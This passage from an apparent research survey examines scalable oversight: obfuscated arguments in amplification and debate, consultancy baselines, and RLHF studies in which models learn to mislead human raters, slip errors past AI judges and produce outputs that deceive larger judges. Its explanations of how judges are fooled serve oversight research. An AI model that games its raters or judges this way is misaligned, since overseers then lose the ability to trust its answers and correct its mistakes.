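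Barnes nevertheless thought that the problem carries over to amplification, and argued so briefly in the discussion under Barnes and Christiano's post. The counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. Such a decomposition can lead to a wrong answer, and people can't always distinguish it from a good one with a right answer unless they expand it completely. Barnes planned a longer post on this, but a reader who later looked for it couldn't find one. Rohin Shah, who summarised the work for a newsletter on AI alignment, similarly wrote that amplification will get the wrong answer if it happens to use an obfuscated decomposition. Shah was unsure whether this would matter in practice, and suspected that general techniques for making AI systems robust might deal with it.

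The 1,024-leaf argument shows how the failure could happen. Suppose that the team wants to find out whether the false claim F is true, and happens to split the question the same way as the debater defending F. Amplification trains the model to answer the questions at each level directly. One level above the leaves there are 512 claims, and exactly one is false. If the model can't quickly identify the false one, its best policy is to answer "true" every time, which is right in 99.8% of cases. The false claim is then marked true, so every copy at the higher levels reports that both halves of its claim hold. The team concludes that F is true, even though all the copies answered as well as they could and nearly all of them were right.

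The RSA example has the same structure, because a model can't learn to see at a glance whether an enormous range of numbers contains a factor. Christiano drew a similar conclusion in a reply in the forum thread *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*. He wrote that amplification's trees can still be arbitrarily big relative to the overseer, but that their size now seemed limited by what the model can do, as in debate.

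Having the copies give probabilities doesn't help much. If each copy gives its leaf a probability of 1,023/1,024, a person who multiplies the figures gets about 37%. But an honest argument of the same length, with steps that the copies are equally unsure about, also gets 37%, so the person again has to accept both or reject both. An honest debater would at least know that F is false and could say so. In amplification, each copy sees only its own subquestion, so this knowledge goes unused unless the person also asks a copy about F directly.

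In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models 1,433 factual questions that take several steps to answer, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The models answered each question both directly and through subquestions that the researchers had checked by hand. On one set of questions, splitting raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter model from 32% to 59%. It did little for three leading models of 2025, and sometimes lowered their accuracy.

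For those leading models, a disagreement between the direct answer and the split one was a good sign of an error. But it didn't reveal the right answer, and in 67% of the disagreements that Madhwal and colleagues examined, both answers were wrong. They suggest that the model should say "I don't know" whenever the two differ. For F, this would stop the team from accepting a false claim, but it would also discard the model's correct direct answer. The comparison also misses any mistake that appears in both answers.

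### Who chooses the split

In the original version of amplification, a person chooses the subquestions and the second model imitates that person. Neither gains anything from a wrong answer, so an obfuscated decomposition could arise only by accident. Christiano and colleagues count this lack of motive as an advantage over human organisations, which have to manage incentives and office politics.

Someone splitting up a question can easily ask an unanswerable one by accident. The plan for comparing transit systems, for example, includes forecasting how many people will use each one and identifying the social consequences of building it. But someone with no stake in the answer has no reason to keep asking such questions for ten rounds, and can try a different split if the helpers seem to be guessing. This is probably the best reason to expect less obfuscation in amplification than in debate.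 Barnes had a similar view of the general problem of persuasive false arguments, telling Filan that "debate will have it" and that amplification might.

That protection depends on training by imitation. Christiano and colleagues expected that many important applications would instead turn the team's judgements into a reward and train the model to maximise it. They also expected that a sophisticated model might take over finding useful subquestions. A model that both chooses the subquestions and gives the answers is rewarded when the overseer approves of the final answer. Training would then reinforce any way of splitting questions that tends to win approval, including ways that hide a mistake among subquestions nobody can answer. The model wouldn't need to intend this or even know that its answer was wrong. Amplification could be worse off than debate in this respect, because the model would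 be in much the same position as the dishonest debater but without an opponent who gains by finding the mistake.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) develops recursive reward modelling, a version of amplification that uses rewards. A person trains one agent by rating its work, then uses that agent to help rate the work of a more capable one. If the second agent writes fantasy novels, the first can summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, so the person doesn't have to read every book. The ratings must cover everything that matters, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody rates. The paper therefore suggests that one agent should split up the evaluation and another should point out what is missing, a role like the critic's in debate. Such a critic might notice that nobody has assessed the dialogue, but would find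 it much harder to spot one wrong assessment among a thousand plausible ones. The paper leaves open whether the helpers' mistakes grow or die out from one agent to the next.

Christiano thought recursive reward modelling had a different advantage, because people can rate an agent's actions after seeing the results. The agent can then act on intuitions that nobody could follow in advance, without having to argue for them. However, a group of weaker agents has to keep a stronger one in check, and failure may be catastrophic.

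Richard Ngo, in a defence of debate, argued that recursive reward modelling takes more computation because it has to run the whole tree of agents answering subquestions, while a debate runs one branch. With two subquestions per question and ten levels of splitting, the whole tree has 2,047 questions and a single branch has 11. Ngo added that proponents of recursive reward modelling probably have much shallower trees in mind. Training the agents one after another, as the 2018 paper proposes, spreads out the computation, but the overseer then has to trust what the earlier agents have learned.

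### Experiments with split questions

Amplification is awkward to test with people. As Barnes explained to Filan, a tree with 30 nodes needs 30 people, because nobody should know what is happening elsewhere in the tree. A debate about the same tree needs two debaters and a judge.

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the nonprofit research organisation Ought ran a small test of factored cognition, the idea that people can do difficult intellectual work by dividing it into small pieces that different people handle separately. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations that counted against it. At least four judges assessed each step of the argument, and each judge saw only one step. A claim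 passed if the judges accepted every step.

Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments, which had about four steps each in their longest form. Without an argument, people did no better than chance. With the arguments, the judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. Ought chose the cut-offs for acceptance after seeing the data, so although the result looks quite good for soundness, it depends on that choice. With other reasonable cut-offs, the same judgements would mean accepting nine false claims and rejecting twelve true ones.

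Even the favourable figures are a bad sign for longer arguments. If 42% of true claims pass all of their roughly four steps, and the judges' errors are independent, then judges accept each good step about 81% of the time. At that rate, an honest argument with 30 steps, about the size of the partly expanded honest trees in the physics experiments, would pass about once in 500 attempts.

Judges accepted false claims mostly because they overlooked missing evidence. One such claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were about the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading, but the reviewer was actually excited about its artistic take on history. The second expert could respond only with quotations, and a quotation can't show that something is missing. Someone who had read the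 review could find the flaw but would have difficulty getting the judges to see it, so these were not obfuscated arguments.

Language models have since made much larger trials possible. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate call to a small model and repeated the call until one answer led by three votes. They also discarded answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, because these often came from confused reasoning. The system made every move correctly.

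If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer is the first to lead by *k* votes with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*). For *p* = 99.9% and *k* = 3, the vote picks the wrong answer about once in a billion steps, which leaves roughly a one in 1,000 chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle. But Meyerson and colleagues' method requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one at every step. An obfuscated argument violates this condition at the false leaf, which every copy thinks is almost certainly true, so more votes would make the wrong answer more likely to win. The researchers also supplied the strategy for the puzzle in advance, so the models never had to decide how to split it.

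*Recursive Language Models* (2025) reports that when models chose how to divide up a task, they often recovered from a bad first attempt, but that attempt still affected how well they did overall. One model, Qwen3-Coder, did worse on average with deeper recursion because it often made syntax errors, which spread to the calls below. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points out that a mistake can also spoil a single long chain of reasoning. It adds that recursion has an advantage because the system discards the working for each subtask, so errors in that working can't contaminate other subtasks. However, a wrong answer still gets passed up, and an overseer trying to trace it has less to look at.

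These trials all deal with ordinary errors, such as slips, gaps in knowledge and bad code. None rewards a model for choosing subquestions that nobody can answer, so the trials don't show how often training would lead to obfuscated decompositions. Researchers also don't know in general which tasks people can usefully split, according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026).

### Knowledge that doesn't split

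Some knowledge may not fit into a tree. Christiano's example is a model that has to translate between English and Klingon, the invented language from *Star Trek*, without ever having seen a translation. Nobody speaks both languages, but the model has read a lot of each and become fluent in them, so it probably has most of what it needs.

Now suppose one answer is that "qapla" means "great success" and another is that it means "minor success". To split the question, someone could ask what the word means in each of the many sentences that contain it. But each sentence gives only weak evidence, and interpreting it requires knowing what the other Klingon words mean, which is no easier than the original question. The model also may not remember the sentences, just as people who speak Spanish and English can translate between them without recalling every text from which they learned a word.

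The model may have the right answer but no way to build it out of easier ones, so amplification loses completeness even if no argument is flawed and everyone involved is honest. Debate has the same problem with this example. Christiano and Barnes turned to a related method, imitative generalisation, in which a model would learn to write explanations that help people make predictions themselves. For Klingon, the explanations might cover the meanings of words, and the test would be whether an English speaker who reads them can predict the next word of a Klingon text. It is hard to ensure that the model writes honest explanations, and Christiano called the approach to translation a "vague hope".

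## Consultancy: one AI adviser and no opponent

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy as a baseline for experiments on debate. A single adviser, the consultant, must argue for the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half, and the judge doesn't know which. The consultant may write twice as much per round as a debater, so that judges can get the same amount of argument in both formats.

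Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a bad case of RLHF, and Julian Michael called it "the stand in for RLHF" in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. In RLHF, as in consultancy, a person rates what one model says and no one is assigned to object, so a rater who can't tell true from false will reward whatever sounds true. Consultancy is harsher than RLHF, because RLHF doesn't instruct a model to defend wrong answers half the time, and a model trained with RLHF may be right far more often than it is wrong.

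### An adviser that picks its own side

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the adviser choose which answer to defend. Training rewards the adviser according to how likely the judge thinks that answer is to be correct. For a new question, the overseer uses the answer that the trained adviser picks. Roger points out that this is almost the same as ordinary RLHF, in which a model also decides what to say.

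Roger argues that it is usually safe to let an untrusted model choose its side. If the best case for the right answer is more convincing than the best case for the wrong one, an adviser trained to convince gets more reward for arguing for the right answer, whatever it would prefer to say. Open consultancy can do better than debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose the adviser has to quote from a large collection of texts, only a few of them in Spanish, and doesn't know that the judge reads only Spanish. In a debate, the judge can decide only the few questions with a Spanish quotation and has to guess the rest, so accuracy is barely above 50%. In open consultancy, the adviser does best by always arguing for the right answer, in case the judge understands the quotation, so the answer it chooses is always right.

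This reasoning fails when both cases are equally convincing. Roger notes that an adviser that wants to mislead can then lead the judge to the wrong answer on every such question, whereas consultancy with assigned sides still gets half of them right. If a question is known to be like this, the advice is to decide at random without consulting an AI. An obfuscated argument creates this situation because an honest argument of the same length looks the same to the judge. But a judge usually cannot tell in advance which questions these are.

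One reader of Roger's post doubted that true answers have the advantage in consultancy even in ordinary cases. The reader could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge would accept either argument if it were the only one shown, but would have to compare them if shown both. A researcher who worked on the consultancy experiments defended the 50/50 split between right and wrong advice because a method's contribution is easier to see when the judge starts at 50%. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by accepting everything.

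### The 1,024-leaf argument without a critic

Suppose a consultant defends the false claim F with the 1,024-leaf argument. A judge who checks 20 leaves misses the false one 98% of the time. The judge can ask the consultant to defend any claim in more detail, but has to guess which branch to follow, just as a critic would. Asking the consultant for its weakest step wouldn't help, since the consultant doesn't know where the flaw is and would have no reason to reveal it if it did.

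A consultancy judge loses the critic who, in a debate, would say that F is false, and may also lose a case for the opposite answer. But a critic whose job is to object would deny a true conclusion too. In theory, then, a perfectly obfuscated argument leaves the judge at roughly 50% with either method, whether one case survives spot checks, as in consultancy, or two do, as in debate.

The errors are less visible in open consultancy. Suppose the adviser is right on 90% of questions, and all its arguments have 1,024 leaves. After 20 checks that find no error, the judge's estimate of the chance that an argument is bad falls from 10% to 9.8%. The judge can reasonably accept each answer, yet 98% of the bad arguments pass the checks.

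*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives rules that would protect a judge from a single adviser, even one with unlimited computing power. The judge repeatedly picks a requirement at random and checks it. The judge accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed, and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out first. According to the paper, each check of one requirement out of *J* exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/*J*. For an argument with 1,024 requirements, the judge needs about 3,070 checks to keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%. This is more than the number of requirements because the same one can be picked repeatedly. A judge with time for only 20 checks rejects every argument of this size, including honest ones.

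Longer reviews also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly faults one in 1,000 correct steps, a true claim has about a 5% chance of surviving 3,070 checks. So the rules restore soundness but lose completeness, as distrusting long arguments does in debate.

### Stories the judge could not read

Debate has usually beaten consultancy in experiments, although theory predicts a tie on obfuscated arguments. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people as experts and judges, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The questions came from the QuALITY dataset and were about science-fiction stories roughly 28,000 characters long. The experts could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine. Judges decided when to stop, and each extra round slightly lowered their score.

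The judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. Debates also finished sooner, after 2.7 rounds on average, compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 played the experts. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, mainly because GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. In consultancy, judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

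With human experts, debate and consultancy each produced about 25 wrong verdicts, and Michael and colleagues examined the causes. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge never got the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. They call this "obfuscating" the evidence, but they mean that the consultant hid it. In debate, the most common problem was that the honest debater failed to present important evidence, which happened in 46% of the errors. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument. Only 4% of the errors, or about one debate, involved an exchange that even an attentive judge would have struggled to follow.

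Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, this time with AI experts that could lie more convincingly. They again used QuALITY stories and verified quotations, and limited each transcript to 900 words.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

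Khan and colleagues also made the experts more persuasive, for example by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This raised the judge's accuracy in debate but lowered it in consultancy. The result fits the idea that an opponent makes persuasive skill useful to the judge. Julian Michael later cautioned that the AI judge was too easy to exploit, because it accepted the consultant's answer around 90% of the time. In a follow-up study with a better-calibrated judge, debate was still the only method that improved as the experts got stronger.

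When the experts had to argue without quotations, the AI judge's accuracy fell in both formats. It was highest when they could use only quotations, so free text mostly helped the side with the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues concede that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and a judge who hadn't read the real one couldn't tell. Their judges' mistakes also resembled the earlier ones. In debate, the honest side had usually chosen poor quotations, and in consultancy, the judge had usually failed to draw out the key passage.

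### Judges who could see the whole question

A judge who hasn't read the story lacks information, whereas people overseeing a very capable AI would often lack skill. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine sets of questions. Three sets came with an article that the judge couldn't see. The other six hid nothing from the judge and covered subjects such as school mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the model used for the experts, and the judges were equally strong or weaker models.

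Debate gave higher accuracy than consultancy with assigned sides on all nine tasks. Kenton and colleagues thought this was probably due as much to the weakness of consultancy, which is easy to beat when the adviser defends a wrong answer half the time. They also compared debate with a harder baseline, in which each judge answered without help. On the text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and the strongest, Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters, both did better without debate. Extra rounds of argument didn't help.

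Kenton and colleagues then compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it chooses and the other has to oppose it. In open consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also a few more of the right ones.

The overall effect therefore depends on how often the adviser is right. On the questions with a hidden article, the adviser chose correctly 88% of the time, and open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than open debate. This doesn't make open consultancy the better way to oversee a model, because a judge who agrees with nearly everything the model says will score well when the model is usually right but will reward its mistakes as readily as its correct answers.

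### A critic that is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal removed the last requirement that a model argue a side it was assigned. One model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A critic, free to agree or disagree, then gives its view, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. They compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic. They tested three pairs of models on 976 programming problems and two pairs on the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where a model has to infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid.

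The judges' score was macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that always agrees gets a low score. The critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairs, although in one of those three the gain fell to about 7 points with a simpler prompt. It had no effect in the other two pairs. Where debate helped, it did so mainly by stopping judges from endorsing wrong solutions.

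Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it reads only the solution, and the judge has to check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two. The gpt-oss-20B judge had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy, but in only 16–31% with a critic present. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The two conditions always occurred together, so the data can't show which one matters more.

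Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict in the three successful pairs. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement agreed with judges who saw the whole exchange 94–99% of the time. Adding a second independent consultant didn't close the gap on the programming problems, which suggests that the benefit comes from the criticism rather than the extra computation.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems, on which debate beat consultancy in two of three pairs. In one of those two, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Debate's advantage there came from avoiding the harm done by the consultant's speeches. For the strongest pairs on code and puzzles, however, debate beat the solution alone by a wide margin.

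Julian Michael objected that a critic with no duty to oppose the proposer isn't debating, and that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". Michael thought researchers should test the adversarial version if the goal is to oversee stronger models. Michael also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate simply because consultancy judges say "correct" more often.

Elasky and colleagues agreed that their method was not adversarial and said that they wanted to test both kinds. To address the worry about scoring, they reported plain accuracy. Debate beat consultancy by about 11 percentage points for both pairs on the puzzles, by 7.6 for the successful pair on code, and by 2.5 and 5.0 for the two successful pairs in mathematics. They also calculated that, for the successful pair on code, the difference in how often judges said "correct" could account for only about one point of the 14-point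 gain in macro-F1. This answers the scoring objection well, but not the more important objection that the method was not adversarial. Their results show that an honest second opinion helps a weak judge, but provide little evidence about the effect of an opponent that argues to win.

### Judges with beliefs of their own

In the experiments with hidden stories, judges began with no opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used judges who already had opinions about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate improved people's accuracy by 4 to 10% more than consultancy did. It also helped sceptics who had initially misjudged the claims, though less than it helped people with mainstream views.

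In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments on less familiar scientific and technological subjects. About half of the participants started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Participants chose between two specific statements, read arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Both debaters had assigned sides, and nobody had a hidden text to quote from.

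Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.25% to 48.75% with consultancy. Only the rise with debate was statistically significant. The contrast is less clear than it looks because the debate group happened to start ten points lower. The percentages are consistent with groups of only about 92 and 80 people, so chance could easily explain the gap of about nine points between the final scores. Even with debate, judges were right only about 58% of the time, which would make them a poor guide for training.

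AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which was not a statistically significant drop. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell slightly more after consultancy. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, dropped from 72% to 48% after debates. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, debate made it even less accurate, but consultancy made it more accurate. They suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when judges have to give up a belief.

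### Advisers that cooperate

Debate did worse than consultancy in a study by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They collected 620 hard multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right, and gave them to weak judges. In debate, each model had to stick to its answer for five turns. In "double consultancy", each model argued without seeing the other's arguments. In disagreement resolution, a new method, the models looked for the premise or step that divided them, and either could change its answer.

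| Method | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

In a comparison across three levels of judge, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest, while debate was about 3 points better for the other two. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a weak judge finds it easier to verify an agreed answer than to choose between two sophisticated arguments.

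Their data suggest a less flattering explanation, that the judge had almost nothing to do. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when they agreed, the judge accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. The method's accuracy is therefore essentially that of the advisers' consensus. It is slightly below the 64.6% that the better adviser in each pair averaged alone, although an overseer might not know in advance which adviser was better.

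Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest, but an obfuscated argument could cause trouble even then. An adviser that knows the right answer but can't find the flaw in its partner's long argument may give way, and the judge then hears no objection. The models often gave way wrongly. GPT-4o abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 36% of its moves and made the opposite change in 50%.

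### Could the opponent find the error?

An opponent helps most when it can show the judge what is wrong. In all these experiments, an informed opponent could in principle have pointed out the errors in a sentence or two.

| Experiment | What the judge lacked | What an opponent could point to |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues; Khan and colleagues | the story | a sentence in the story, with a verified quotation |
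| Kenton and colleagues, hidden article | the article | a passage in the article |
| Kenton and colleagues, nothing hidden | skill in mathematics, logic or science | a wrong step in a short solution |
| Elasky and colleagues | skill in programming, puzzles or mathematics, and the tests or answer key | an input that breaks the program, an inconsistent grid or a wrong step |
| Rahman and colleagues; Carro and colleagues | background knowledge | a false statement of fact |
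| Jiang and colleagues | expert knowledge | a disputed premise or inference |

The opponents didn't always succeed. Debaters chose the wrong quotations, critics approved faulty programs, and Jiang and colleagues' advisers agreed on a wrong answer in more than a third of cases. These were failures of skill or knowledge on short problems, and a better opponent could have avoided many of them. An opponent no stronger than the advocate couldn't avoid failing against an obfuscated argument. Carro and colleagues say their task was hard because of its subject matter, not because it took many steps of reasoning.

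Programming especially favours the critic, because an input that makes a program crash proves the program wrong even if nobody has found the bug. The critic can refute the conclusion without addressing the argument for it. Elasky and colleagues say that the worry about obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their work, because that worry concerns a different structure of debate and an imbalance in computing power. A better reason seems to be that such short refutations are available. If a judge could have settled the physics questions of 2019 with a quick experiment, the judge wouldn't have needed to find the flaw in the argument either.

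In these experiments the opponent could in principle always locate the error, so they measure how much a judge gains from having it pointed out. That gain disappears for obfuscated arguments, so debate's ten-point lead in the story experiments can't be carried over to them. The experiments also give no reason to think that consultancy handles such arguments better, since its judge has even less information. None of these studies gave judges the same obfuscated argument with and without an opponent, though the physics arguments would suit such a test.

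An opponent might still help in that test without finding the flaw. In the successful pairs on code and puzzles, judges who heard the critic scored within three points of the critic itself. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of debate's current benefit probably comes from judges accepting the critic's verdict without checking it. Deferring to the critic could also help with an obfuscated argument, since an honest physicist who says "I disagree" gives the judge useful information even without naming the faulty step. But the disagreement is useful only if the physicist was free to agree, and a critic rewarded for winning does not have that freedom.

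## RLHF: training an AI on its raters' approval

In the consultancy experiments, a judge who accepted a wrong answer made a single mistake. Under RLHF, the same mistake also makes the model more likely to give that kind of answer again. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, call RLHF the most popular method of post-training, the phase in which developers turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. It works as follows:

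1. People rate a model's answers, or say which of two they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, because people are too slow and expensive to rate every answer.
3. The original model produces new answers, and training adjusts it towards the ones that the reward model scores highly.

In RLAIF, the score comes from an AI judge. Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a rater with limited time approves of it, and the automatic score that stands in for that approval during training. Only the score affects what the model learns. Researchers say a model is reward hacking when it raises its score without doing the task better, and judge hacking when it does so by exploiting a judge's errors.

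### What approval selects

Training on approval can produce convincing errors even if nobody designs them. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, makes an obvious mistake on 38% and makes a subtle mistake on 2%. Raters approve 90% of the correct answers, since some are hard to follow, 10% of the obvious mistakes, and 95% of the subtle mistakes, which happen to read smoothly. Suppose also that training proceeds in rounds, and that each round scales the share of each kind of answer in proportion to its approval rate.

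| Rounds of training | Correct | Obvious mistake | Hidden mistake | Answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 38% | 2% | 60% |
| 1 | 90% | 6% | 3% | 85% |
| 10 | 95% | 0% | 5% | 90% |
| 50 | 67% | 0% | 33% | 92% |
| 100 | 12% | 0% | 88% | 94% |

For the first ten rounds, training works as the developers intended. After that, no obvious mistakes remain, and the small difference between 90% and 95% approval determines what the model learns. Real training is messier, but there too the approval rate keeps rising while accuracy falls, so the developers can't use it to decide when to stop.

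The flawed 1,024-leaf argument does nearly as well as a sound one under this kind of selection, because 20 checks miss its flaw 98% of the time. Training takes about 35 rounds to halve the flawed argument's share relative to sound arguments. If the sound argument loses 3% of its approvals because it is slightly harder to read, training favours the flawed one.

The danger is greater when the model has no sound argument to offer. If raters give little credit for "I don't know", an obfuscated argument earns 98% of the full reward and an honest answer earns almost nothing. The model can then learn by trial and error to rest its answers on claims that nobody can settle, even if it can't detect that its conclusions are wrong. So RLHF has the same weakness as debate on such arguments, although it assigns no one to defend a wrong answer.

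### Wrong answers that people approved

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF, with nothing added to encourage deception, makes wrong answers more convincing to people. For a reading task, they hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors. Each had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a story was right, with the story and the model's argument on screen. For a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on inputs of their own. The evaluators saw both answers the model gave before RLHF and answers it gave after, without knowing which were which.

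The reward for the programming task shows how raters' habits get into training. In a pilot, evaluators tested each program on only 2.4 simple inputs on average. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for any program that passed the two easiest tests in the set. Passing those tests predicted the evaluators' verdicts better than full correctness did.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval of all answers | Wrong answers approved |
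|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements on the same task | 6.0 points | from 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 9.4 points | from 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. On the reading task, the models learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for a false account of the story. On the programming task, their code became harder to read and had fewer of the common mistakes people look for, and the faulty programs passed the evaluators' own tests.

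Later work has weakened the reading results considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the stories. Under those conditions, the model can't learn to answer correctly, because the reward model can't score answers by whether they are correct. When they reran the original set-up, the model ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

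They then repeated the training with a newer model, the full stories and some smaller fixes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they put the shortened stories back, accuracy stayed close to chance but the reward hacking did not return, so the cuts alone don't explain the original result.

Chandna and colleagues reran only the reading version based on general preferences and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The 24.1-point rise in approved errors comes from the other reading version, whose reward model also lacked the stories. On the programming task, training cut off about a third of the problems, so those results are affected too, though less. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in normal training. They seem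 to be right about the reading task.

### Judges that are larger than the model

More recent experiments use AI judges, which lets researchers follow the hacking step by step. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models on school mathematics problems. The judge saw the problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer, and it stayed the same throughout training. The results below are for a half-billion-parameter model, tested on 200 new problems before training and after 150 steps.

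| Size of the judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | from 68% to 100% | from 33% to 9% |
| 3 billion parameters | from 57% to 91% | from 33% to 25% |
| 7 billion parameters | from 47% to 58% | 33% throughout |

All three judges were larger than the model that fooled them. When Wang used the correct answers as the reward instead, the small model's accuracy stayed at about 32%. Using judges for the reward can therefore explain why its accuracy fell, but not why it failed to improve. A model three times the size gained about five percentage points when the correct answers were the reward, but made no comparable gain with any judge.

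The errors that got through were often simple. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, then gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer with a score of 0.82 out of 1.

Wang found that judges which were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were usually fooled less by the end. The evidence on what determines how quickly a judge is fooled is less clear. In two comparisons planned in advance, the judge with the bigger lead in ability over the model was fooled sooner, in one of them 3.5 times sooner. This counts against the idea that the gap in ability determines the speed, but Wang had only 12 combinations of judge and model, too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own quality.

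A stronger judge doesn't necessarily reveal the problem either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a much larger one, then used the small judges to train other models. When the small judges scored immediately, their scores for the models kept rising while the large judge's ratings fell. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the large judge's ratings rose too, because the models had learned to produce outputs that deceived both judges. Those outputs also deceived GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular benchmark, where it preferred a small model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

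### Adding a critic to the training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether an opponent helps during training. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve about 66% of the problems by itself. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

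They compared three kinds of training:

- With the judge alone, the model writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
- With a critic, a second copy of the model reads the solution and writes a short critique before the judge decides. The judge votes eight times. If six votes favour the solution, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training updates the same model in both roles.
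- With the correct answers as the reward, no judge is needed. This shows roughly how much the model could learn from perfect feedback.

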